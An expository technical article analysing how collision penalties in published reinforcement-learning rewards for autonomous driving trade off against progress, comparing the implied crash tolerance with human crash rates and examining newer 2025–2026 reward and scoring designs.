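*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) stops a crashed car where it is but keeps it in the simulation. The car can't make any more progress, so it loses about as much reward as if the episode had ended. It also becomes an obstacle for the other cars.

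Two cars with almost identical collision penalties can have very different incentives to avoid a crash if a collision ends the run for only one of them. Sisask draws each car's collision weight at random between 0 and 1, and a collision ends the run if the weight is at least 0.5. At 10 metres per second, a weight of 0.49 gives a penalty of 0.98 and a weight of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1. But the car with the higher weight also loses 0.25 for every waypoint it hasn't reached, which adds 5 if there are twenty of them.

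*ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) examines a case in which a collision interrupts the drive without ending it. A one-tenth-scale car learns on a real track, and after a collision a separate controller backs it away from the wall so that it can resume. Standard algorithms treat the collision as the end of the episode, so they leave out the reward that follows, even though driving continues a few seconds later. Honda and colleagues call this loss a "hidden collision penalty" and propose penalizing the car only for the time it spends recovering.

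One driving reward is the car's speed in units of 10 metres per second, minus ten times that speed at a collision. At 3 metres per second and 20 steps a second, the car earns 0.3 per step and loses 3 when it crashes, so the penalty alone equals the reward from 10 steps, or 1.5 metres of driving. If the crash ends the episode, the car also loses all later reward, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the total loss equals about 16 metres of driving. In simulation, the car took 38 steps on average to recover, and adding only the reward lost during that delay to the penalty gives a total of about 6 metres.

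Honda and colleagues compared three versions on three simulated tracks. The version that ignored recovery time traded the least distance for a crash, and it crashed in every test run. The version that treated crashes as final traded the most distance, but it still crashed in 70 to 87 per cent of runs. The version that penalized recovery time was the safest, crashing in 3 to 33 per cent of runs. The researchers explain that the learning algorithm failed to reproduce the sudden drop in value just before a final crash, and that the shallower drop produced by penalizing recovery time was easier to learn.

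The new crash penalty does not explain all of the improvement, because the method also subtracts a running average from the rewards. Without that step, penalising crashes by recovery time gave unstable training and crashes in 50 to 97 per cent of runs. The algorithm also learned the penalty imperfectly. With recovery lengthened to 640 steps, the discount factor implied that a crash should leave about 0.2 per cent of the value of later driving, but the algorithm's estimate was 31 per cent.

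### Time limits

A simulator also stops episodes when time runs out, and the learning algorithm has to treat that differently from a crash. Many algorithms estimate the value of a situation by adding the reward just received to the discounted estimate for the next situation. After a crash that ends the drive, the next estimate should be zero. Using zero is wrong when the time limit cuts off a drive that would have continued, and *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a common mistake. It makes future driving look less valuable than it is, so less extra distance is enough to offset one more crash.

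When the time limit is a real part of the task, an agent can sometimes crash without losing any reward. Pardo and colleagues built a small example in which a car sits in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue moves the car up one place with probability 0.5, while overtaking does so with probability 0.8 but has a 0.1 probability of a collision that ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit, and there is no penalty for a collision.

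With no time limit, staying in the queue is better than overtaking if the discount factor is above about 0.86, and worse if it is below that. With a time limit, the better choice depends on how much time is left. A car that is one place from the exit with one step left should overtake, because crashing and arriving late both earn nothing. Pardo and colleagues found that a car that could observe the remaining time learned to adjust its risks to the time left, while cars that couldn't learned various worse strategies.

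### Clipping

Some training programs clip rewards, replacing anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) groups clipping with discounting as two common ways of training software on an objective different from the one used to evaluate it. Clipping became common in work on Atari video games, where scores vary so much from game to game that the same training settings would otherwise fail across them. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points, which clipping reduces to 1. The software then learns to collect frequent rewards rather than large ones.

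Clipping can remove most of the penalty for a crash in a driving reward. Knox's example gives 1 for reaching the destination and −1,000,000 for a collision, so driving beats parking only if the car completes more than a million trips per crash. After clipping, the collision counts as −1, and the car needs to complete only more than one trip per crash. Clipping leaves small rewards unchanged, so it can also distort a ratio less visibly. If a car earns 0.01 per metre and loses 100 for a collision, a crash cancels the reward from 10 km of driving before clipping and from 100 metres after it.

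Dividing every reward by a million instead would preserve the ratio, giving −1 for a collision and 0.000001 for arriving. Van Hasselt and colleagues propose a method that chooses the scale automatically. It tracks the running mean and spread of the values the network is learning to predict, and uses them to rescale those values for training. Whenever the scale changes, the method adjusts the network's last layer so that predictions in the original units stay the same.

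With one of the settings they discuss, no rescaled value can exceed 100 in size, however large the original. If a value of −1,000,000 followed a run of values near zero, the method would rescale it to about −100. The rescaled values for an arrival worth 1 and an outcome worth 0 would then differ by only about 0.0001. Rescaling preserves the ratio, but the network has to learn from that very small difference.

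Clipping applies to the reward at each step, so a car can still lose much more than the clipping limit when a crash ends its episode. With rewards clipped to between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the marginal loss from a crash can reach 100, but no crash penalty, however large, can raise it further.

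## What nine rewards from 2017 to 2020 imply, against human crash rates

The survey that introduced the break-even distance covers rewards published up to 2020, so its results are now historical. Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues and some from respected venues that specialise in automated driving. They chose ten for close study, arbitrarily by their own account. One of the ten describes a lane-changing task in which collisions appear to be impossible, which left nine rewards to test.

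Seven of the nine rewards give a higher return to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that stays parked. The two that rank these outcomes correctly are Isele's left turn and LeTS-Drive, with break-even distances of 0.11 km and 1.02 km. Under all nine, a car that crashes as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would still score better by driving than by idling. Knox and colleagues did not calculate returns for the nine papers they studied less closely, but after examining those rewards they expected that a similar proportion would fail.

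### The nine rewards

Besides the rewards from Isele's left turn, LeTS-Drive, and Toromanoff and colleagues, the nine include one from *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the simulator of that name. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) trained a car to get through a roundabout, and Liang, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained CIRL to drive from camera images. Min, Kim and Huh (2019) worked on highway driving. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) used a learned policy to direct a motion planner. Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018) used a racing game.

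In the table, P is the collision penalty and r is the net reward per kilometre of crash-free driving. The survey does not give r or P ÷ r, but both follow from its assumptions about speed and step length. The CARLA penalty comes from the simulator's code instead. The returns are from the survey, with the LeTS-Drive misprint corrected.

| Reward | P | r per km | P ÷ r | Return, crash halfway | Return, parked |
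|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toromanoff | 1 | 1,200 | 0.8 m | 599 | 25 |
| Chen | 10 | 9,800 | 1.0 m | 601.5 | −50 |
| Liang (CIRL) | 100 | 36,000 | 2.8 m, or 31 m with a second in the opposite lane | 16,900 | 0 |
| Min | 10 | 1,354 | 7.4 m | 673.9 | 0 |
| CARLA 2017 | about 25 at 30 km/h | 1,000 | 25 m | 501 | 0 |
| Wang | 50 | 450 | 0.11 km, or 0.18 km with the arrival bonus | 174.8 | −3,711 |
| Jaritz | none | 108,000 | 0 | 532,980 | 0 |
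| Isele (left turn) | 10 | 40, counting the arrival reward | 0.25 km | −10.1 | −1 |
| LeTS-Drive | 2,326 at walking pace | −786 | none, because r is negative | −2,342 | −120 |

A car that drives farther than P ÷ r before crashing still ends with a positive return. Under Chen's reward, a car that drives two metres and then crashes gets a higher return than one that never moves.

### Why the distances are so short

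Chen's reward gives a car its speed in metres per second, up to a maximum of 5, and subtracts 10 for a collision. The car collects the speed reward ten times a second. At 5 metres per second, each step covers half a metre and earns 5, so the car earns 10 per metre, or 9.8 after a small penalty for time. The collision penalty cancels the reward for only about one metre of driving. Slower driving hardly changes the reward per metre, because the car earns less per step but takes more steps to cover the metre. A reward for speed at every step is therefore a reward for distance, and its size depends on the number of steps per second and the unit of speed.

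CIRL uses the same arrangement but measures speed in kilometres per hour, which multiplies the reward for each metre by 3.6. Its penalty of 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian is ten times Chen's, yet it cancels the reward for only 2.8 metres of driving. With speed in metres per second, the same penalty would cancel the reward for 10 metres. CIRL also subtracts 100 at every step in which the car overlaps the pavement or the opposite lane, so one second on the pavement loses 1,000, ten times the penalty for hitting a pedestrian. The 31 metres in the table come almost entirely from Knox and colleagues' assumption that the car would spend one second in the wrong lane before the impact.

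In the racing game, the reward is the car's speed in kilometres per hour, added 30 times a second, with no penalty for a collision. The episode ends if the car stops making progress, leaves the road or goes the wrong way. Knox and colleagues caution against judging a racing game by real-world safety standards. Of the other eight rewards, six fail the comparison with human crash rates.

Min's reward rises from 0 per step at 40 km/h to 1 at 80 km/h, with small terms for overtaking and changing lanes. Knox and colleagues had to guess the step length and took the common figure of 30 steps a second. At ten steps a second the 7.4 metres would become 22. At 60 km/h instead of 80, with 30 steps, they would become 11. (The survey prints a return of 1,357.9 for a successful drive. Its own terms add up to 10 more than that, apparently because the collision penalty slipped into the sum. The ranking is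 the same either way.)

Wang's reward has the largest P ÷ r of the seven. Unusually, nearly all of what the car earns on the way is for keeping clear of other vehicles, at 7.5 a second when none is within 20 metres. A slower car collects this for longer on every kilometre, so it earns about twice as much per kilometre at 30 km/h as at 60, and P ÷ r is 0.06 km instead of 0.11 km. Some rewards in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* have a similar feature, a small bonus for each step without a collision. This bonus raises r and so lowers the number of kilometres per crash at which driving earns more than never setting out, even though it looks like a safety measure.

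*Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which is outside the survey, also trains a car in CARLA and rewards speed at each step, but it subtracts 200 for a collision, twenty times Chen's penalty. With this larger penalty, P ÷ r is about 20 metres at the desired speed of 8 metres per second and ten steps a second.

### Whether other assumptions would rescue the seven

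Knox and colleagues wrote to the researchers to get details such as Chen's 50-second time limit and the length of Min's track. Where no information existed, they had to make assumptions, some of which raise the resulting estimates while others lower them.

Some of the survey's choices favour the papers by making the crash penalty larger. For CIRL, the survey assumed a crash with a vehicle, which loses 100, rather than with a tree or a pole, which loses 50. The second spent in the opposite lane adds 1,000 to the penalty. The survey also assumed that cars drive at the speed that earns the most and incur no avoidable penalties. These assumptions count against the papers because they make r as high as possible, which makes a crash easier to offset.

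The idle baseline matters a lot for LeTS-Drive, but it doesn't change the count of seven, because all seven crash returns in the table are positive. The survey gave Wang's parked car −3,711, because it collected penalties at the roadside until time ran out, and Chen's −50. If both had scored zero, the crashed cars would still have scored higher, with 174.8 for Wang's and 601.5 for Chen's.

A shorter trip makes crashing score worse than staying parked under only one reward, Wang's, and only if the parked car scores zero. The survey assumed a 1 km trip for most of the CARLA papers, but in the tests that Dosovitskiy and colleagues ran, the average distance to the goal was between 100 and 770 metres, depending on the task and the town. On a 100-metre trip, Wang's car earns about 22 points before crashing at the halfway point and then loses 50, which leaves it at about −28. That is worse than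 the zero for a car that never sets out, but much better than the roughly −416 for a car that waits at the roadside until time runs out. Under the other CARLA rewards, crashing still scores higher than staying parked on a 100-metre trip. Toromanoff's car, for example, scores 59 if it crashes at 50 metres and 25 if it stays still.

### What "collision damage" meant in CARLA

The reward in the original CARLA paper gives 1,000 points per kilometre of progress towards the goal and subtracts 0.00002 times the increase in collision damage. The survey took damage to run from 0 to 1, where 1 is a total loss. On that reading, a crash that destroys the car loses 0.00002 points, as much as the car gains from 0.02 millimetres of progress, and nearly all of the deterrent comes from the separate penalties of 2 points for overlapping with the pavement or the opposite lane.

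The paper does not support that interpretation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues state a range of 0 to 1 for the pavement and lane terms but no range for the damage term, and elsewhere they describe the simulator's collision value as "cumulative impact". According to *Measurements*, a page of CARLA's documentation, this value is the sum of the impulses from each collision. An impulse is roughly the car's mass times the speed it loses, in kilogram-metres per second.

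CARLA's *release 0.8.0* (2018) introduced those standard units in March 2018, several months after the paper appeared. The code that the CARLA team published with the trained agent confirms that the agent learned in the old units. A comment states this, and the program multiplies each collision reading by 100 to recover them. The training settings published with the code give distance a weight of 0.01, which matches the paper's 1,000 per kilometre only if the program measures distance in centimetres. The program also divides collision readings by 500,000 for cars and objects, and by 100,000 for pedestrians, before passing them to the neural network, which would make no sense if the readings were between 0 and 1.

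A 1,500 kg car that hits a wall at 30 km/h and stops loses 12,500 kilogram-metres per second of momentum, or 1,250,000 in the old units. Multiplying that by 0.00002 gives a penalty of 25 points, equal to the reward for 25 metres of progress. 30 km/h is a fair choice of speed because the published code cuts the throttle there. The training settings turn reward clipping off, so the penalty would have reached the learning algorithm unchanged.

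The corrected penalty is more than a million times the survey's figure, but crashing still scores higher than staying parked. On a 1 km trip, a car that crashes halfway gets about 475 points instead of 501, and a parked car gets 0.

Measuring harm by impulse can also penalize hitting a pedestrian much less than hitting a wall. If the simulated pedestrian has the mass of a real one, about 75 kg, being struck at 30 km/h involves an impulse of about 625 kilogram-metres per second, and the car loses about 1.25 points, one twentieth of what it loses for hitting the wall. Dosovitskiy and colleagues noticed that their reinforcement learning agent hit pedestrians less often than it hit anything else, and suggested that the large penalty might explain it. That is doubtful unless CARLA's pedestrians were much heavier than people. The pedestrians also try to avoid vehicles, which may help explain why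 the agent hit them less often.

### How far people drive between crashes

Knox and colleagues took their human crash rates from the AAA Foundation's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths*, a 2017 research brief that gives crashes per 100 million miles by driver age in the United States. They plotted the youngest drivers, aged 16 and 17, who travel the least distance between police-reported crashes, and drivers aged 50 to 60, who they say travel the most. But in the brief, drivers aged 60 to 69 are the safest by most measures, so the distance plotted for the safest drivers may be slightly too low.

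Their third human figure is for a drunk teenager. They divided the distance for ages 16 and 17 by 37, Peck and colleagues' (2007) estimate of how much a blood alcohol concentration of at least 0.08 per cent multiplies crash risk. Researchers estimate such multipliers by comparing drivers who crashed with drivers who didn't. *Crash Risk of Alcohol Involved Driving* covers drivers from 2,871 crashes in Long Beach and Fort Lauderdale. A week after each crash, researchers returned to the same place at the same time of day and sampled two other drivers for comparison. About 8 per cent of the crash drivers they could have tested gave no breath sample, against 2 per cent of the comparison drivers. If people who refuse tend to be drunker, the samples alone understate the risk.

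According to the survey, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still be acceptable under LeTS-Drive, the strictest of the nine rewards. Since LeTS-Drive's figure is 1.02 km per crash, the drunk teenager would have one police-reported crash in about 2,000 km. Multiplying by 37 gives about 75,000 km for the sober one. The 2,000 is rounded and the 37 is rough, so these distances are good only to an order of magnitude, which for a sober teenager is near 100,000 km. The drunk teenager drives nearly 20,000 times as far per crash as Isele's 0.11 km, and the sober one drives about 74,000 times as far as even LeTS-Drive's 1.02 km.

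Knox and colleagues chose these drivers because American states license 16- and 17-year-olds but forbid anyone to drive drunk, so the risk that society will accept should lie somewhere between the two. They call these bounds very rough, with good reason. States may tolerate new drivers' crash rate partly because everyone has to be a new driver before becoming an experienced one, and that argument doesn't obviously extend to a finished product. The lower bound is also generous, since the ban on drunk driving covers people in their fifties too, whose sober crash rate is much lower than that of teenagers.

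The factor of 2,000 also assumes that the LeTS-Drive car collides at walking pace. For a collision at 5 metres per second, the reward falls short of the drunk teenager's figure by a factor of about 180, and at 10 metres per second by a factor of about 45. Police-reported crashes probably happen nearer to these speeds than to walking pace, so a factor in the tens or hundreds is a fairer estimate for LeTS-Drive. This range also applies only to a car that would otherwise wait out the two-minute limit. For rewards with a flat penalty, the shortfall does not shrink at higher speeds, because the penalty is the same however hard the impact.

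### Which crashes to count

A crash rate depends on what counts as a crash. The AAA Foundation brief distinguishes all police-reported crashes from nonfatal injury crashes, and it reports deaths separately. More severe crashes are rarer, so the distance between them is longer, and the same driver can look a hundred times safer by one measure than by another.

A collision in a simulator is usually any contact. According to CARLA's *Sensors reference*, the collision detector registers an event whenever the car hits something, including buildings and bushes. The matching human rate would count every contact, including scraped bumpers and clipped kerbside bins that nobody reports. People have more of these contacts than police-reported crashes, so the survey's comparison makes the rewards look somewhat worse than it should.

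If a share q of all contacts are reported to the police, a break-even distance of D per contact corresponds to D ÷ q per police-reported crash. With one contact in five reported, LeTS-Drive's 1.02 km becomes 5.1 km. For LeTS-Drive's figure to match the drunk teenager's, only one contact in 2,000 could be reported. For CARLA's 25 metres to match it, the share would have to be about one in 80,000. Unreported scrapes can therefore explain part of the gap, but nowhere near all of it.

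Injury and fatality rates are the right comparison for a penalty meant to represent injury or death. To use them, a designer needs to estimate how many simulated collisions would have hurt someone, which requires at least the speed at impact and what the car hit. Most of the nine rewards ignore the speed. CIRL and CARLA distinguish people from objects, but CIRL gives the same penalty for hitting a pedestrian as for hitting a vehicle, and CARLA applies the same weight to all three of its collision readings.

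The AAA Foundation counts drivers involved in crashes, so a collision between two cars counts twice. This suits the comparison, because a reward penalises one car for a crash whoever else is involved, and the matching human figure is crash involvements per vehicle-kilometre. Dividing a country's crashes by the total distance driven would understate that figure. Fault also complicates the comparison, because police figures include drivers who were stationary when somebody ran into them, whereas CARLA leaves out collisions that happen while the car is moving at less than 1 km/h.

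Even the number of collisions can depend on a counting rule. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested their agents, a collision did not end the drive, and a continuing violation counted as a new one every two seconds, so ten seconds against a wall would be five collisions. The reinforcement learning agent, driving in traffic in the town where it had trained, went 0.42 km between collisions with fixed objects, 0.58 km between collisions with cars and 17.8 km between collisions with pedestrians. Adding the three rates gives one collision every 240 metres. That is about ten times the 25 metres at which its reward breaks even, so judged by that reward, the agent was worth deploying. In the same test, a system built from hand-designed modules went about 4.7 km between collisions, and one trained to imitate recorded driving went about 1.5 km.

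Knox and colleagues describe two measures of automated cars' performance on public roads, both based on reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires from companies. The first is miles per disengagement, where a disengagement is any time the automated mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. The second is miles per collision, which can be calculated from a company's mileage and its collision reports. Companies must report every collision, so this measure is closer to a simulator's count than police records are, and comparing it directly with police-reported human crashes would make automated cars look worse than they are.

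Safety drivers distort it in the other direction. A cautious driver who takes over early prevents collisions the software would have had, which raises the miles per collision and lowers the miles per disengagement. A reward that ends an episode at every collision assumes nobody is there to take over, so the right comparison for its break-even distance is the collision rate of cars with no human behind the wheel.

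## What rewards published in 2025 and 2026 imply

Reward designs have changed since 2020. Some now give no reward until the car arrives, some multiply their terms together, and some let a user choose the collision weight after training. Collision penalties in these papers range from 0.5 to 3,000, but a larger penalty does not necessarily cancel more driving. The penalty of 3,000 cancels 13 per cent of the reward for one crash-free episode, while a penalty of 1.5 in another paper cancels the reward for one and a half completed trips.

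The calculations below assign a return of zero to a car that never sets out. Where the penalty depends on speed, they assume a collision at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). They express the marginal loss from a crash as a distance of crash-free driving.

### Rewards that pay only on arrival

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy by self-play, with copies of the same policy driving all the cars. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, produced 1.6 billion km of driving. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* uses a similar reward and lists all its terms, so the trade between distance and crashes is easier to compute there.

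A car in that paper earns 1 for reaching its goal. One policy trains on a simple reward, with a base collision penalty of 0.5, and another on a complex reward, with a base penalty of 3.0. Both penalties rise by 0.1 for each metre per second of speed, so at 10 metres per second they are 1.5 and 4. A time step lasts 0.1 seconds, and a collision removes the car from the scene.

Under the simple reward, arriving has a return of 1, staying parked 0 and crashing halfway −1.5. This reward puts the outcomes in the right order, unlike most of the older ones, because the car earns nothing for the half trip it completes before crashing. Driving breaks even with parking at 1.5 successful trips per crash, or two trip lengths per crash if we include the half trip that ends in the crash. For the complex reward, the break-even distance is four and a half trip lengths, ignoring its smaller terms.

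To convert trip lengths to metres, we need the distance to the goal, which varies by scene. The test scenes come from recorded traffic in which 100 metres is between the 75th and 90th percentiles of goal distance, and the benchmark's interactive set leaves out goals closer than 10 metres. For goals 10 to 100 metres away, the break-even distance is 20 to 200 metres for the simple reward and 45 to 450 metres for the complex one.

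When a car that was certain to arrive crashes, it incurs the penalty and misses the goal reward, a total loss of 2.5 under the simple reward and 5 under the complex one. Discounting can't reduce these losses below 1.5 and 4, so the discount factor matters much less here than in a reward for steady driving.

Three other recent rewards also pay for reaching places:

- *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* gives 1 for the goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision, without ending the episode. Both the break-even distance and the marginal crash price are three quarters of a trip.
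- SceneFactory gives 45 for the goal and subtracts 6 for a collision, which ends the run. Leaving out the smaller terms, its break-even distance is 0.63 of a trip, and a car that was sure to arrive loses the equivalent of 1.13 trips.
- Sisask gives 0.25 for each waypoint. At the highest collision weight, a crash at 10 metres per second subtracts 2, the reward for eight waypoints. That is 80 metres if the waypoints are 10 metres apart and 800 metres if they are 100 metres apart.

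The complex reward in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* also penalises discomfort, which can make risking a crash score better than braking hard. It subtracts 0.05 for each time step in which the car accelerates or brakes harder than 3 metres per second squared. A car braking from 10 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared takes two seconds, or 20 steps, to stop, so it loses 1 point, as much as the goal is worth. A collision loses 5 points, so the best policy brakes that hard only when carrying on would bring a more than 20 per cent chance of a collision.

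A gentler stop avoids the discomfort penalty but needs about 17 metres instead of 10, so the problem arises when a hazard appears at short range. The simple reward has no comfort term, so it doesn't penalise a hard stop. Although the complex reward has the larger collision penalty, it can make a car less likely to brake hard in an emergency.

### Rewards that pay along the way

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) designed the reward in *CaRL* around one main term, route completion. A car earns 100 points for completing its route, spread over the steps in proportion to the distance covered in each. Breaking a soft rule, such as the speed limit, multiplies the points earned in that step by a factor below 1. A collision ends the episode and subtracts 1 point.

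The test routes are 1 to 2 km long. If the training routes are similar, the one-point collision penalty is worth 10 to 20 metres of progress. A car that crashes halfway finishes with 49 points, while a parked car gets 0. Losing the rest of the route is a much larger deterrent than the penalty. Without discounting, a crash halfway loses 51 points including the penalty, or 0.5 to 1 km of driving. With a discount factor of 0.99, ten steps a second and a speed of 10 metres per second, the total loss is worth only 110 to 120 metres.

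*Beyond Policy Support* (Selim, Cipriani and Johansson, 2026) trains a policy on recorded drives, without a simulator. The policy commits to chunks of 32 steps, or 3.2 seconds. Each step earns up to 1 for progress at the speed limit, multiplied by factors for staying in lane, keeping a safe gap, comfort and similar qualities. A collision, or leaving the drivable area by more than half a metre, replaces the reward for the whole chunk with −5, and the learning algorithm counts no reward after that chunk.

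At the default speed limit of 13.9 metres per second, a step covers 1.39 metres. The −5 penalty alone equals five steps of reward, or 7 metres, but a crash also cancels what the car has already earned in the chunk. A crash in the middle cancels another 16 steps of reward, so the break-even distance is about 29 metres. The marginal distance traded for a crash is longer still. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, crash-free driving is worth 100 from the start of a chunk, so choosing a chunk that contains a crash loses 105, or about 146 metres of driving. Lower quality factors change this distance very little because they reduce the reward for progress and the value of the future together. If they halve the reward, the distance rises to 153 metres.

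Chen, Gong and Yang (2025), in *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases*, trained a car to keep its place between a vehicle in front and one behind. They suggest a crash reward of about −3,000, the largest penalty in this section. The car earns a reward for every step without a crash. In the version where that reward is fixed, a crash-free episode earns 22,500 points. If that version also uses −3,000, the penalty equals 13 per cent of that total, and a car that crashes halfway through still ends with 8,250 points, compared with zero for never setting out.

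The discount factor is 0.99999, close enough to 1 to ignore over a short episode. A crash halfway through loses 14,250 points, or 63 per cent of a full episode's reward. The distance the car travels in an episode is not given, but if it is between 100 metres and 1 km, the penalty alone is worth 13 to 133 metres of driving and the whole loss is worth 63 to 633 metres. As with Wang's reward, these distances shrink if the car drives more slowly.

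*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz, 2025) combines a fixed core reward with style rewards that the user can weight. On a clear road, the core reward gives up to 1.75 a step for driving at the target speed. It adds 0.25 for each waypoint, about every 5 metres. A collision with another vehicle subtracts 5, plus 0.1 times the acceleration at impact, and ending the episode subtracts another 5. Both collision terms are 1.7 times as large when the car hits part of the surroundings instead of a vehicle.

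With ten steps a second and a target speed of 30 km/h, the car receives a reward of about 1.8 per step. A light collision with another car cancels the reward from 5 metres of driving, and a collision with a wall at an acceleration of 100 metres per second squared cancels the reward from 14 metres. These figures leave out the style rewards and another progress term, which would shorten the distances. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward trades about 90 metres of driving for a crash at the margin.

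The same core reward subtracts 3.5 for every step of unnecessary idling. Three steps, or 0.3 seconds, subtract 10.5, slightly more than the 10 for a light collision with another vehicle. The collision is still worse overall because it also forfeits future reward, but a learner that counted only immediate penalties would score better by lightly hitting the car in front than by idling for three steps.

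### The distances compared

| Reward | Main assumptions | Break-even distance | Marginal crash price |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, simple | Goal 10 to 100 m away; no discounting | 20 to 200 m | 25 to 250 m |
| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, complex | As above; smaller terms left out | 45 to 450 m | 50 to 500 m |
| *Building reliable sim driving agents* | Goal 10 to 100 m away; drive continues after a crash | 7.5 to 75 m | 7.5 to 75 m |
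| Jaeger and colleagues | Routes of 1 to 2 km; discount factor 0.99, ten steps a second, 10 m/s | 10 to 20 m | 110 to 120 m |
| Selim and colleagues | Speed 13.9 m/s; full quality factors; crash in mid-chunk for the break-even distance | 29 m | 146 m |
| Chen and colleagues | Episode of 100 m to 1 km; crash halfway for the marginal price | 13 to 133 m | 63 to 633 m |
| Surmann and colleagues | Speed 30 km/h; style rewards left out; discount factor 0.99 | 5 to 14 m | about 90 m |

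For the rewards given along the way, the break-even column shows the crash loss divided by the reward per metre, as in the table of older rewards.

Every break-even distance in the table is under half a kilometre. The human figures are so much higher that better information about goal spacing or discounting would not make up the difference. The newest rewards permit about as many crashes as those from 2017 to 2020.

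### When a limit sets the price

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) adds a cost, separate from the reward, that combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm, for everyone on the road. Training maximises the expected return subject to a limit on the expected total cost. To enforce the limit, the algorithm multiplies the cost by an adjustable number, called a Lagrange multiplier, and subtracts the result from the return. It raises the multiplier while the policy's expected total cost is above the limit and lowers it, no further than zero, while that cost is below the limit.

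The multiplier sets how much return counts as equal to one unit of risk, but nobody writes it into the reward. Suppose a fast policy has a return of 10 and a risk of 0.02, and a slow one has a return of 8 and a risk of 0.01. If the risk limit is 0.015, the best solution mixes the two, and the multiplier is the extra return divided by the extra risk, 2 ÷ 0.01, or 200. If the limit is 0.03, the fast policy already satisfies it and the multiplier is zero.

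Dividing the collision penalty by the progress reward would therefore understate the deterrent whenever the limit binds. To compute the full trade, a reader needs the multiplier at the end of training as well as the reward weights. The limit also makes the trade depend on the roads, because the same limit is harder to meet on a crowded street than on an empty one.

### Scores that multiply

Researchers often rank finished policies by a score that multiplies its terms. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* scores each test drive from 0 to 1. The score is a weighted average of comfort, alignment with the lane and distance from its centre, multiplied by three factors, one each for reaching the goal, staying on the road and causing no collision. Each factor is 1 if the car succeeded and 0 if it failed, so any one failure makes the score zero.

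A car that crashes scores zero, but so does a parked car, because it never reaches the goal. Driving therefore can't score lower than parking, and the score would favour driving even if the car crashed on 99 trips in 100.

Among cars that are already driving, a crash loses at most the score of one episode, which one additional successful trip of the same quality makes up for. The reward therefore trades at most one episode's distance for a crash. For a 15-second test drive at 10 metres per second, that limit is 150 metres. Lengthening the drives to 15 km would raise it a hundredfold without changing the formula.

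In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, the policy trained on the simple reward scored higher on the benchmark than a rule-based planner, although it caused more collisions. Both were tested in 1,000 difficult scenes where the other vehicles replay recorded movements. The rule-based planner caused collisions in 3.1 per cent of scenes, reached the goal in 21.2 per cent and scored 20.7 out of 100. The learned policy caused collisions in 21.2 per cent, reached the goal in 63.7 per cent and scored 39.7.

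The learned policy would still have scored 39.7 if it had stopped safely and waited in every scene where it caused a collision, because a car that waits too long gets the same score as one that hits somebody. The published collision rates are therefore a better guide to safety than the ranking.

The driving score used with the CARLA simulator is less abrupt. Surmann and colleagues give its formula as the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. With a factor of 0.6 for a collision, a car that completes the route scores 60 after one collision, 36 after two and about 22 after three. The first collision takes off 40 points, the second 24 and the third 14, whereas a weighted sum would subtract the same amount each time. The deduction also depends on how far the car gets. A car that completes a tenth of its route loses only 4 points for its first collision.

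Jaeger and colleagues designed their reward so that it and the driving score both reach their maximum when the car completes the route without an infraction. The two can still differ widely for imperfect drives. If a car collides just before the end of its route, the reward falls from 100 to about 99, while the driving score, with the same factor of 0.6, falls from 100 to about 60. A policy that can't avoid every collision could therefore maximise the reward and still take risks that lower its expected driving score.

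Multiplication has a different effect when a planner uses it to compare possible manoeuvres. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* also tests a hybrid of a rule-based planner and a learned policy. The planner proposes 15 trajectories and gives a score of zero to any that would collide, leave the road or make no progress. If any trajectory scores above zero, the car follows the one with the highest score, so no gain in comfort or speed can make up for a predicted collision. If they all score zero, the learned policy takes over, because the scores no longer distinguish a scrape from a serious crash or from standing still.

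### Choosing the weights at run time

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also trained their policy over a range of rewards, which is called reward conditioning. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* uses the same technique for the cars in its test traffic. At the start of each episode, the training program draws ten numbers for every car. Most are reward weights, and two are thresholds: a speed limit and a minimum time to collision with the car ahead. The numbers determine the car's reward for that episode, and the network also receives them as inputs.

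Over many episodes, the network learns which behaviour suits which weights. The operator can then enter any values from the same ranges and get the matching driving style without retraining. The published settings include a base collision penalty of 0.3 for an aggressive driver and 3.0 for both a normal and a cautious driver.

The base penalty ranges from 0 to 3 during training. At 10 metres per second, the full penalty ranges from 1 to 4 and the break-even distance from 1.5 to 4.5 trip lengths, so the operator can change that distance by a factor of three. With goals 100 metres away, a break-even distance of 75,000 km, roughly what a sober teenage driver achieves, would need a penalty of about 750,000. The network has never received an input that large, and there is no reason to expect it to respond sensibly.

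One experiment changed only the normal driver's base penalty, from 3.0 to 0.3. At the speeds these cars drove, the full penalty fell from 3.9 to 1.2. With the other penalties left out, the share of trips on which the reward tolerates a crash rose from 20 to 45 per cent. But the share of scenes in which the car caused a collision rose only from 3.7 to 4.9 per cent.

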